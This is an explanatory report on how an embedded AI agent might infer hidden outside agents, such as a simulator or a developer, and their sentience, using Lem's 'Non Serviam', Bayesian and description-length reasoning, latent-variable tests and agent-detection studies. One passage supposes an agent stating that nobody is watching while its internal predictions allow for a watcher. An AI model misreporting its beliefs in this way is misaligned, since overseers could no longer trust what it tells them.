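# How artificial agents can infer the existence and sentience of outside agents from observation

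## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial agent, such as a program in a simulated maze or a language model working on a task, knows its surroundings only through the inputs it receives. Some of those inputs may come from another agent it cannot perceive, such as the engineer who built the surroundings or another program that shares them. Whether the artificial agent could work out that the other agent exists, and work out whether it feels anything, is a question partly for probability theory and partly for philosophy of mind. Experiments with infants, adults and machines are also relevant.

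The Polish writer Stanisław Lem explored the problem early in fiction. His 1971 collection *A Perfect Vacuum* (*Vacio Perfecto* in the Spanish edition) includes a review of an imaginary book, "Non Serviam" by a Professor Dobb, about "personetics", the manufacture of reasoning beings inside a computer. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) reprinted the piece in English in *The Mind's I*.

The beings, called personoids, have language and emotions but no bodies. Their world consists of mathematics and has no space or light. A personoid registers changes in its own state and can tell whether they come from outside or arise in its own mind. It can also explore. The programmers leave much of the world unfinished, and the detail fills in wherever the personoids choose to investigate. Dobb runs the computer fast so that generations pass, then slows it about once a year to listen. The personoids can't detect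 the change because everything in their world slows together, leaving no steady clock to compare against.

Dobb's experiment has run for eight years, or 300 generations and more than two thousand years by the personoids' reckoning. The idea of a single, personal creator appears by the eighth generation. Much later, a thinker named EDAN 197 reinvents Pascal's wager, arguing that a believer loses little if the belief is false and gains eternity if it is true. ADAN 300 disagrees, arguing that a creator able to make the world could make its own existence as plain as that of the things in it. If a creator exists, it chose not to do this and left believers and unbelievers to argue on equal terms, so it cannot justly punish anyone for unbelief. *Poetry, Philosophy, or Science?* (Mudhammam, 2014) quotes the principle from the English text as "when there is no full certainty, there is no full accountability".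 Miracles would not help, because an occasional intervention meant as a signal looks just like a repair, and a world that needs repairs reflects poorly on its maker. ADAN concludes that the personoids owe a creator nothing, but never decides whether one exists.

Dobb, who has been listening, finds the argument unanswerable. He made them and has never told them so. *Personetics* (2005), a blog post about the story, quotes his afterword: "I can enlarge their world or reduce it". He will not announce himself, because that would feel like asking for something.

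The personoids reason competently in a world that somebody does run, yet they leave open whether it has a creator. Lem arranged this by giving them a creator, Dobb, who tries hard to stay silent. Even Dobb leaves a trace, because his computer has room for only a hundred personoids and he deletes the surplus from time to time. From inside, this should look like a population limit that the world's mathematics doesn't explain, but nobody mentions it in the debates Lem recounts.

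### Observers and outside agents

A personoid is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the environment it perceives and acts in and cannot observe that environment from outside. Many formal models instead separate the agent from the environment and connect them by a fixed channel. The difference matters when something happens to the agent itself. For example, an anvil dropped on an embedded agent ends its computation, but models with a fixed channel cannot represent the channel closing.

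The observer is the embedded agent whose beliefs this report examines. An outside agent is one that the observer cannot perceive directly and can know only through its effects, though it may still live in the observer's world.

Lem also gives an example of this. The processes that make up two personoids sometimes drift into each other and begin to overlap. Each personoid then finds foreign material in its own thoughts, much as a person might sense a presence or hear voices. The material comes from a neighbour that runs on the same mathematics, and each personoid gets rid of it by backing away until the two have separated.

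Dobb is a simulator, an outside agent who runs the observer's whole world. Nobody in that world can move away from him, and its laws do not limit what he can do in it. An observer who suspects a hidden neighbour can use what it knows about how its world works to narrow down what the neighbour could have done. That knowledge is much less useful with a simulator, who can suspend the regularities it rests on.

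A simulator can also interfere with the observer's reasoning. In a short piece that Hofstadter and Dennett include in their book, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines characters in a novel trying to infer what their author is like. Nozick allows that they may find clues, but the author writes each inference they draw and decides whether they find it convincing. Dobb does not interfere in this way, but he could, and a personoid has no independent way to check that he hasn't.

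Many real cases fall between the neighbour and the simulator. For example, a developer testing a software agent may control every file the agent can open, and therefore everything it can observe, without altering the computation it uses to reason about those files.

### A cause, an agent, a mind that feels

People who ask whether "someone is out there" are usually asking three questions at once. Is there an unseen cause, meaning anything unobserved that helps explain what the observer sees? Is that cause an agent? Is it sentient, meaning that it has experiences, especially ones that feel good or bad?

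Another of Lem's creatures shows what goes wrong when an observer confuses these. Christianity Today's *And They All Said the Same* (1978) retells the tale of Mymosh, a thinking machine that came into being when a jug happened to strike something and a long series of further accidents wired up some logic circuits. Mymosh sees its reflection in a puddle, judges itself perfect, and concludes that its maker must be very good. It is right that something it never saw brought it about, but that something was a chain of accidents involving no agent, so there was nobody to be good. An observer's confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether it has a maker, since ADAN 300 has one and cannot tell.

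Calling the cause an agent adds the claim, roughly, that an observer will predict it better by supposing it has beliefs and goals (philosophers call this the intentional stance) than by looking for a plain rule that links inputs to outputs. Many unseen causes fail that test. The ceiling of a hundred personoids would be good evidence that something limits their population, but a personoid who noticed it could reasonably suspect a law of nature or a resource that runs out before suspecting a professor running them on a small computer.

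Evidence that an agent has aims does not settle whether it is sentient. In "Non Serviam" the bare computer, before anyone loads a personetic program into it, can hold a conversation, use the word "I" and beat the best chess player in the world. Lem's reviewer insists that nothing in it can be amused or frightened, and that it is psychologically nobody. Even if that verdict is wrong, an opponent who received only the computer's chess moves would have every reason to credit it with the aim of winning, but the moves would be the same whether or not the machine felt anything. Hofstadter and Dennett raise the same worry about a robot that describes its inner life in all the right words, asking how anyone could tell that it was not fooling them. This is the problem of other minds, and it is harder when the other mind is also out of sight.

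The personoids barely discuss whether their creator can feel. ADAN remarks that a creator who was not all-powerful would deserve compassion, and that none of their theologies allows for one. This describes Dobb rather well. He gets electricity bills every quarter, his superiors at the university will one day order him to switch the machine off, and he writes that anything the personoids said to him would shame and hurt him. The personoids can't observe any evidence of this.

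An observer can be confident that an unseen cause exists but much less confident that it is a sentient agent. Suppose the observer is 90% sure of the cause, gives a 60% chance that such a cause would be an agent, and gives a 50% chance that such an agent would be sentient. The probability that there is a sentient outside agent is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. A single observation, such as a readable message, can change all of these probabilities. But strong evidence for a cause may leave the 60% and the 50% unchanged.

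### What it means for an artificial agent to believe something

The word "belief" can also mean different things for an artificial agent. A robot that tracks its position with a statistical filter has beliefs in the most literal sense, because it computes and stores a probability for each place it might be. A trained neural network generally keeps no such record, but it may have an internal state that changes with the evidence for a hypothesis and guides what the network predicts next. It seems fair to call that state a belief. "Belief" can also refer to a statement made by an agent that uses language, such as "someone built this place".

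These need not agree. An agent might state that nobody is watching because its training rewarded that answer, while its predictions allow for a watcher. It might also compute a correct probability that no later step uses. EDAN 197's wager similarly separates what a personoid says from what it believes, since it offers a reason to profess belief but no evidence that the belief is true. A personoid who took the advice would start professing belief but, if it was honest with itself, would assign the same odds as before.

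Dobb is unusually well placed to notice such a gap because his instruments record both what the personoids say to each other and what they think privately. For researchers who study real systems, statements are by far the easiest evidence to collect, but a statement alone doesn't show what the system's predictions depend on.

### Watching and intervening

How much an observer can learn depends on whether it only watches or also intervenes, meaning that it changes a system from outside the system's normal course. Suppose a lamp in the observer's world comes on whenever a certain door opens. The observer cannot tell from watching alone whether the door turns on the lamp or something unseen controls both. It can find out by opening the door itself at random times. If the lamp still comes on every time, the door (or the act of opening it) turns on the lamp. If the lamp stays dark, something else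 had been controlling both.

The personoid that retreats from an intruding neighbour gets evidence in this way almost by accident. When it moves, the foreign thoughts stop, so they probably came from whatever it moved away from. The method is weaker against a simulator, who could read the observer's random choice as the observer makes it and light the lamp to match. Dobb's rule against contact also blocks the method, because the personoids can experiment on their world and see it respond, but Dobb will not respond to anything they do.

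### Weighing the evidence

*Odds* (Lem, 1978) likens probability to the cane of a blind man in a room full of furniture, who wouldn't need it if he could see. It also distinguishes uncertainty that someone else could resolve from uncertainty that nobody could. The personoids' uncertainty about a creator is of the first kind, since Dobb knows the answer, but they themselves can only reason about it using probability.

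The standard way to use it is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Take two rival hypotheses, A and D, and some evidence E:

P(A given E) / P(D given E) = [P(A) / P(D)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given D)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of D before considering this evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under D. Multiplying the two gives the updated odds.

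Suppose an observer in a grid world leaves a block in the open each evening, and one morning finds it back on the square where it first stood. Hypothesis A is that a hidden agent puts the block back, and hypothesis D is that blocks drift at random. The observer starts at odds of 1 to 99 for A. It estimates that the kind of agent it has in mind would return the block on 60% of nights, and that drift would land it on that square on 2%. The likelihood ratio is 60/2, or 30, so the new odds are 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. If the block returns again the next night, independently, the odds become 900 to 99 and the probability rises to about 90%.

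That calculation favours a hidden agent too quickly because it included only two hypotheses. A third is that the floor slopes gently and the block always slides back. Suppose the slope has a prior of 5%, the agent 1%, and drift the remaining 94%. The slope hypothesis predicts both returns with certainty, so after two nights its prior multiplied by its likelihood is 0.05, against 0.0036 for the agent and about 0.0004 for drift. The agent's probability is now just under 7%, whereas the same observations gave 90% when the slope was left out. A likelihood ratio compares a hypothesis only with rivals the observer has thought of, so an observer that overlooks causes such as slopes will often infer agents that aren't there.

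The same formula applies to ADAN 300's situation. If a creator hides perfectly, everything the personoids observe is equally probable whether or not the creator exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so their odds stay equal to their prior odds however long they observe.

The most general proposal for choosing a prior is the Solomonoff prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program that would output the observer's data as a candidate explanation, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth as much. This makes the preference for simple explanations precise, and is closely related to description length, the number of bits needed to state a model and then the data using that model. However, no computer can calculate the prior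 exactly, and program lengths depend somewhat on the choice of programming language.

This prior ranks programs only by their length and by whether they reproduce what the observer sees. The shortest program that outputs everything ADAN 300 will ever observe must contain the rules of the personoids' world and some account of the deletions. It doesn't have to contain Dobb, unless computing his universe and then locating his machine inside it somehow takes fewer bits. An ideal reasoner with this prior could therefore predict everything that ever happened to it and still put most of its weight on explanations that leave out its creator.

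## From an unexplained regularity to an unseen cause

An observer that cannot compute the Solomonoff prior can still write down a few candidate descriptions of its data and compare their lengths. Statisticians call choosing the shortest one the minimum description length principle. This principle gives a learner that has only recorded its observations a reason to look for connections between them, because when two things keep changing together, a description that connects them takes fewer bits than one that treats them separately.

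### What a regularity is worth in bits

An observer watches two lights for 100 trials. Each light is on in half of the trials, and the two match (both on or both off) in 90 of them. If the observer records each light separately, it needs one bit per light per trial, or 200 bits in all.

A better code records the first light in full, for 100 bits, and then records only whether the second one matched. An event with probability 0.9 costs about 0.152 bits to record and its rarer alternative costs about 3.322, so the average cost is

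0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per trial,

or about 47 bits for all 100 trials. That brings the total to 147. The observer must also pay to state the model, which here mostly means stating the number of matches. This could be anything from 0 to 100, so it takes about 7 bits. The joint description comes to roughly 154 bits and saves 46.

If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, a saving of 46 bits gives odds of about 70 trillion to one against the description that treats the lights as unrelated. Early on, after ten trials with nine matches, the joint description saves less than 2 bits, so the odds are under 4 to 1.

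However, the observer has good evidence only that the lights are connected, and the connection need not involve anything unseen. The first light might drive the second and fail 10% of the time, or the second might drive the first. Or a hidden switch might control both, with each light independently copying it wrongly about 5.3% of the time. The lights would then match when both copy correctly or both copy wrongly, which happens in 0.947² + 0.053², or about 90%, of trials. Each combination of lights has the same probability under all three arrangements, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them stays at 1, even after a million trials.

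Description length favours a direct link between the lights, because a hidden switch takes extra bits to describe. An observer that always chose the shortest description would therefore settle on a direct link even if the switch were real. Flipping one light by hand and watching the other would help tell the two explanations apart, as with the door and the lamp. An observer that can't reach the lights needs more things to watch.

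### Four measures of one cause

Suppose the brightness of several lamps varies continuously, and one unseen quantity, such as the supply voltage, affects them all. A lamp's loading is the correlation between its brightness and the voltage. If the voltage's influence is linear and nothing else makes the lamps' brightness vary together, the correlation between any two lamps' brightness is the product of their loadings.

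With three lamps this is no use as a test. There are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so the observer can nearly always find loadings that fit. Four lamps have six correlations but only four loadings, and the surplus makes the hypothesis testable. Writing r₁₂ for the correlation between lamps 1 and 2, a single unseen cause requires that

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃,

because each product contains all four loadings exactly once. This is the tetrad constraint. As Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, recount, the idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 Spearman noticed that pupils' marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics were correlated, and argued that a single factor, general intelligence, lay behind them all.

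The table works out the three products for several arrangements of four lamps.

| Arrangement | r₁₂r₃₄ | r₁₃r₂₄ | r₁₄r₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unseen cause, loadings 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| The same, plus a direct link that raises r₁₂ by 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| A chain in which each lamp drives the next, neighbours correlated at 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Two unseen causes correlated at 0.5, one behind lamps 1 and 2, the other behind 3 and 4 | 0.168 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
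| Two unseen causes correlated at 0.5, one behind lamps 1, 2 and 3, the other behind 4 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| No unseen cause: lamp 1 drives the others, with correlations 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The test rules out the chain, the extra link and the two-and-two split, but not the last two rows. The last of these is awkward because it contains no unseen cause.

*Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2012) adds a check for whether one of the observed variables is causing the others. It uses partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after allowing for a third. If lamp 1 drives the others, allowing for it leaves no correlation between lamps 2 and 3. If the voltage drives them all, some correlation remains because lamp 1 is only an imperfect guide to the voltage. With the loadings in the first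 row, this partial correlation is about 0.21. The paper's algorithm uses both checks to sort a large set of variables into groups that share an unseen cause, provided each cause has at least three measured effects with no other source of correlation.

The three-and-one split is harder to exclude. Silva (2010), in *Measuring Latent Causal Structure*, states that in a linear system where no visible variable affects another, equal products establish that some unseen variable, once known, would make the four measures independent. That variable need not cause all four. In the fifth row, the cause behind lamps 1 to 3 has this property, even though it does not act on lamp 4 and is only correlated with something that does.

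Many small causes can also imitate a single large one. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed this with dice. Thomson imagined giving ten tests to 36 boys and made each score the sum of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice thrown for each boy, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five. The scores therefore had no general factor, meaning a cause common to all ten tests. Thomson and some students threw the dice and applied Spearman's own criterion, on which a value near 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor. The average was 1.04. The correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a comparable design with a real general factor, and Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand boys to begin to tell the two designs apart.

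The test can also miss a shared cause. Ying and colleagues give an example in which two of the four measures depend partly on the square of the unseen variable. If that variable is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and all the coefficients are 1, the covariance products are 3, 1 and 1, so an observer relying on the constraint would reject the true explanation. They also note that in nonlinear systems the constraint sometimes holds even when the four measures do not share a single cause.

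### A learning agent that forms hidden variables

In all of this, a statistician chooses the variables and runs the test. Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, asked whether a very simple agent could infer hidden variables through trial and error.

The agent's world contains 27 objects, one for each combination of three masses, three charges and three sizes. The agent never observes these properties and knows the objects only as the numbers 1 to 27. It has six experiments, each with three possible outcomes. Mass determines what happens when an object hangs from a spring or is struck, charge determines how it affects a compass or responds to a test charge, and size determines what happens when it is grasped or put in a bucket of water. In each round the agent receives a random object, chooses an experiment and predicts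 the outcome. It rewards itself if the prediction is right, and a random guess is right a third of the time.

The agent could memorise every result, which would take 162 entries, one for each pairing of object and experiment, or about 257 bits. Giving each object three hidden values, and recording for each experiment which value matters and how, takes only about 153 bits. The shorter description would justify the hidden variables, although nothing in the agent's training measures description length.

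The agent's memory is a network with three layers. The first has a node for each object, and the last has a node for each of the 18 possible predictions. The middle layer has nine nodes that mean nothing at the start and work as labels the agent can attach to objects. To make a prediction, the agent takes a random step from the object to a label and another from the label to a prediction, favouring stronger connections. A correct prediction strengthens the two connections it used, while unused ones slowly fade back to their starting strength. A "boredom" rule makes the agent drop an experiment once it strongly favours one outcome for that object. Without this rule, the agent could collect rewards forever by repeating one safe prediction.

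After five million rounds, the agents predicted correctly at least 90% of the time. Agents without the middle layer, which could only memorise, reached a similar level in about ten thousand rounds.

Ried and colleagues then looked for the hidden variables inside the trained agents, using two methods. The first examines the connections from objects to labels. Every object has exactly one mass, so if three labels stand for the three values of mass, each object should connect strongly to exactly one of them. The researchers scored every subset of the nine labels this way, and in one agent labels 2, 6 and 7 stood out as one set and labels 3, 4 and 8 as another. The second method starts from the predictions and groups experiments whose outcomes depend on the same labels. In the same agent, it found both sets and a third, labels 0, 1 and 5.

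Across 20 agents, the analysis of predictions gave an average of 3.00 ± 0.32 hidden variables (the true number was three), each governing 2.05 ± 0.30 experiments (the true number was two). Each variable had three values, and the estimates were 3.03 ± 0.19 from the object connections and 2.73 ± 0.29 from the predictions. The agents' representations were therefore roughly right, but the values were not always clearly distinct. On average, the researchers could identify only 7.65 different labels as the best representatives of the nine values.

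The slow learning helped on cases the agent had never seen. The researchers withheld all feedback about one object in one experiment and later tested the agent on that case. Agents without the middle layer stayed at chance, 33%, while agents with it scored 69%, with a spread of 25 percentage points. An agent that has learned from the spring that object 14 has a certain label can use the same label to predict what a blow will do to the object, much as a person does after concluding that an object is heavy.

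This is an early and very small demonstration, and the researchers gave the agent some help. They provided nine labels, exactly the number needed for three variables with three values each. In preliminary tests, fewer labels seriously hindered the agents, and extra labels slowed learning slightly. Every outcome was also fixed and depended on only one variable. The agent never represents the proposition that a hidden variable exists, so it believes in one only in the weaker sense that applies to trained networks.

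Work on learning latent causes has since relaxed some of the assumptions behind the statistical tests, though it mostly concerns fixed datasets rather than agents that explore. Ying and colleagues describe conditions that other researchers proposed in 2019 and 2020 for working out how hidden variables are related when the relationships are linear and the variables are not normally distributed. They contribute a version of the tetrad constraint for nonlinear systems. Roughly, it takes four measures and tries to transform two of them so that each responds to the unseen cause just as a third does. If the four measures are independent given that cause, the third measure and the two transformed ones must have the same average at every value of the fourth. Applied to real data, the test supported a common factor behind four tests of spatial ability, and another behind attitudes to four kinds of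 dishonest behaviour.

### Counting unseen units from the motion of visible ones

An object's mass stays the same while the agent studies it, but other unseen causes change over time. The agent can infer how many there are from how they push visible things.

An observer might see the position of a single block at three moments in each of several runs. The positions are 1, 1, 1 in the first run, 0, 1, 2 in the second, and 1, 2, 3 in the third. The third run is the sum of the first two, and if the block glides at a constant speed, every further run will also be a combination of the first two. Two independent patterns account for all the runs, so the system has two variables, one of which is hidden because the observer sees only the position.

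Haehne, Casadiego and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Hidden Units and Network Size from Perceptible Dynamics*, a paper that first appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2019, turn this into a general method. An observer who can measure n units of a network records them at k moments in each of M runs, starting from different conditions. Each run becomes one column of a "detection matrix". If the system is linear, or close enough to linear near some state, each column is a combination of the starting values of all N units, including the hidden ones. The rank of the matrix, meaning the number of columns that aren't combinations of others, therefore cannot exceed N. With enough runs and enough moments (M and n × k both at least N) it normally reaches N and stops rising, so

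number of hidden units = rank − n.

The observer needs no model of how the units interact. In simulated linear networks of 100 units without noise, measuring about 10% of the units was enough for a reliable count, which required slightly more runs than there were units.

Noise complicates this because no column is then an exact combination of the others, so the rank keeps rising with each run. Haehne and colleagues instead measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the data, find the largest drop in contribution from one pattern to the next, and assume that the patterns after it are noise. In a simulated biochemical network with weak noise, the count could still be exact, given more runs. They expect the method to work poorly when noise dominates, when very few units are visible, or when all the visible units are in one cluster of the network.

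Even perfect data may not reveal how many hidden units there are. Porfiri (2020), in *Validity and limitations of the detection matrix to determine hidden units*, proved that for linear systems the rank counts only the part of the system that leaves a distinguishable trace in the visible units. For example, if three units in a row each drift towards the average of their neighbours, and only the middle one is visible, the two outer units affect it only through their sum. However many runs the observer records, the rank stops at two, so the observer infers one hidden unit when there are two. If the observer could see an outer unit instead, the count would be correct. In a star-shaped network, where one central unit connects to all the rest, the observer must see all but two of the units to count them correctly.

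*Revealing system dimension from single-variable time series* (Börner, Haehne and colleagues, 2023) showed that observing one variable is mathematically sufficient to count all the variables in a system, if each leaves a distinct trace. In practice, the count depends on numerical precision and on how often the observer takes measurements. The same simulated system, started from the same conditions, gave the right count with one sampling interval and too low a count with another.

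In *Inference of the size of nonlinear network systems from perceptible dynamics*, Brovia, Zino and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more strongly nonlinear networks by grouping similar runs and building a separate matrix for each group. Their motivating example is an ecologist studying two competing species who wants to know whether an unseen third competes with both. In simulations, observing one unit was usually enough to infer the size of a network of fewer than ten. For networks of 20, observing about half of the units gave exact counts when the runs started from nearly identical conditions, and densely connected networks needed far fewer. Measurement noise below 1% of the typical signal made almost no difference.

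An embedded agent also can't restart its world a hundred times, but it may not have to. *The detection matrix as a model-agnostic tool* (2022) applies the method to mechanical structures using a single observation, and Brovia and colleagues allow one long recording to be cut into shorter segments that serve as separate runs.

These results suggest that, when there is little noise, a rank higher than the number of visible variables is good evidence that something is missing from the observations, whereas a rank equal to that number is weak evidence that nothing is missing. The missing variable may be mundane, such as the block's own speed in the gliding-block example. The methods also assume that hidden units follow fixed rules, so a person who intervened in the system at irregular times would probably look more like noise than like an extra unit.

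Where noise is unavoidable, an observer can instead weigh a model's fit against its complexity. *Data-driven inference of hidden nodes in networks* (2019) does this with recordings from real neurons, assuming that others went unrecorded. The model explained the recorded neurons better with each hidden neuron added, so fit alone could not determine how many to include. Once the calculation also accounted for the model's complexity, the best number of hidden neurons was four.

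### Different hidden structures, the same observations

More data would resolve some of these ambiguities. Thomson's dice give slightly different correlations from a true general factor, and a large enough class of boys would reveal the difference. The two lights would stay ambiguous however much data we had, because the rival arrangements predict exactly the same observations. Statisticians call such a structure non-identifiable.

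The dispute over intelligence contains another example. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compares Spearman's single factor with a modern version of Thomson's many overlapping causes, and reports that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but offer "radically different interpretations of how the brain works".

Unseen causes are often non-identifiable when several of them act on the same things. Let U and V be independent, normally distributed causes with equal variance, both of which affect every lamp. Define P as (U + V)/√2 and Q as (U − V)/√2. P and Q are also independent and normally distributed, and any lamp's response to U and V can be described equally well as a response to P and Q with different loadings. Measuring the lamps cannot distinguish one pair from the other, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Silva describes an extreme case in which the hidden variables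 outnumber the visible ones and each affects all of them. The correlations then satisfy no constraint, and infinitely many models fit.

An observer can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by finding an asymmetry. In Porfiri's three-unit example, the inferred number of units is correct if the two hidden units act on the visible one with different strengths, because their effects no longer merge into a simple sum. If P and Q are not normally distributed, usually only one pair of causes is independent. An observer that finds no asymmetry and cannot intervene can still choose the shortest description, but that choice comes from its prior, not its observations.

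Even an agent that fully identifies the structure learns little about what the unseen cause is. Silva points out that connecting a hidden variable to a real entity requires knowledge of the domain. The four lamps with correlation products of 0.168 could be responding to a fluctuating power supply or to somebody turning a dimmer, or a simulator could be computing their brightness from a stored number. The six correlations could be the same in all three cases, so deciding whether the cause has goals takes a different kind of evidence.

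## Deciding whether an unseen cause is an agent

The timing of changes in the lamps' brightness might show whether somebody is turning a dimmer. If the lamps brighten whenever clouds cover the window and dim when the sun returns, an observer could predict the next change by assuming that someone wants enough light to read by.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the intentional stance works out what a rational agent would believe and want in the system's position, and predicts that the system will act accordingly. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and one who takes the design stance predicts from what the system was designed to do. In Dennett's view, an observer may call something an agent when doing so helps to predict it.

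Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The goal description is shorter even though the network only reacts to the current board and does no planning.

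### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The observer records what went into the system and what came out, and asks how probable the outputs were under each kind of description. Md is the average probability that all the device descriptions give to the outputs, weighted by their priors. Mg is the corresponding average over agents with different goals. If agents and devices start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

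P(agent given the behaviour) = Mg / (Md + Mg).

They tried this in a small grid world with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right. Considered as a device, it reacts only to its last move and to whatever is directly ahead, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible contexts. If a context comes up n times and the triangle takes the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times in it, the device mixture gives those actions a probability of

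3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

and multiplies the results for all the contexts. In effect, the observer learns the triangle's habits from scratch in each context. The first action in a new context has a probability of 1/4, and an action becomes more probable each time the triangle repeats it.

If the triangle is an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons. It chooses a best move with some unknown probability, called its reliability, and otherwise chooses another move. The observer uses inverse planning, working back from the moves to the goal that would have produced them, and averages the probability of the moves over every reliability from 0 to 1. If each of the T moves is the single best move towards a balloon, this average is 1/(T + 1).

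For example, the triangle might make eight moves, each the single best one towards the magenta balloon. The average for that goal is 1/9 and its prior weight is 1/4, so the agent mixture gives the moves a probability of at least 1/36. The other three goals can only add to this. If every move occurred in a new context, the device mixture gives the moves a probability of (1/4)⁸, or 1/65,536. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then more than 0.999.

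The probability of an agent falls to about 0.82 if all eight moves repeat one action in one context, as when the triangle crosses an empty room in a straight line. The probability of those moves under the device mixture is then 3! × 8!/11!, or 1/165.

That still seems high for something that has only moved in a straight line. Part of the reason is that the device mixture gives no special weight to rules such as "always move right". If the observer reserved a tenth of the device weight for four such rules, one per direction, the probability of the observed moves under the device mixture would rise to about 1/33, and the agent probability would drop to about 0.48. The choice of priors can therefore determine whether the observer infers an agent when the behaviour is this simple.

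The table gives the results for six paths. Each cost is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower cost means a better explanation, and a difference of 2.3 means that one path is about ten times as probable as the other.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
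| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

These verdicts mostly match common sense. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues had to allow for agents that occasionally switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1 (lower is better), which was worse than the device description.

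The wall-follower is less clear because it could be described as wanting to avoid walls. The calculation included only the four balloons as possible goals, so a triangle that really wanted to avoid walls would also have been classified as a device. An agent whose goal is missing from the observer's list can easily look like a device or noise. The calculation also cannot reject both the agent and device descriptions, so it gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, even though neither description explains the path well.

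In principle, the observer could use the Solomonoff prior for both mixtures, but this weakens the distinction between them. One possible program computes the best moves for any goal supplied to it, so the observer can describe any agent as a device that runs this program on the agent's goal. This description is longer than the description as an agent only by the fixed length of the program. The evidence for "agent" over "device" can therefore never exceed the program's length in bits, however long the observer watches.

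Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises explanations for the time they take to compute. This can create the opposite problem, where everything may start to look like an agent, because their agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The value of the intentional stance seems to depend partly on the observer's computing power, since someone who could calculate anything instantly would gain little from explaining behaviour in terms of goals.

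### Changing what the actions do

A goal can also describe behaviour perfectly by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. "It wants to stop the water" fits everything the rock does, but the rock would stay where it is even if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues also object that comparing descriptions by length tells us little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the plain description is already about as short as it can be.

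They define an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A shop that sets its prices to make a profit would set different ones if its customers cared less about price and the owner knew this, whereas the rock would not respond to a change in its effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with a probability of

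0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. A mouse that wants cheese and knows these odds will go right.

An observer who only watches can't distinguish the mouse, which chooses right every time, from a clockwork mouse that always turns right.

The discovery algorithm relies on experiments that change the rules of the situation. The visible variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets cheese. Each has a mechanism that the experimenter can also measure and change. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the one for the position is how the ice works, and the one for the cheese is where it usually lies. The experimenter varies one variable or mechanism at a time while holding the rest fixed, and notes what responds.

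If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the mouse starts choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn this. It also switches to the left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now reverses three moves out of four. So the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, while the clockwork mouse responds to neither.

The algorithm then has to work out which the mouse values for its own sake, its position or the cheese. The experimenter makes the supply of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Its response to the cheese can't be explained in the same way, because nothing in the model depends on the cheese.

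In the last check, the experimenter disconnects the mouse's choice from its position, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse had been adapting because of what its choices achieved, it should stop adapting to the location of the cheese. The mouse does stop, so the algorithm labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal. For the clockwork mouse, the algorithm finds no decision and no agent.

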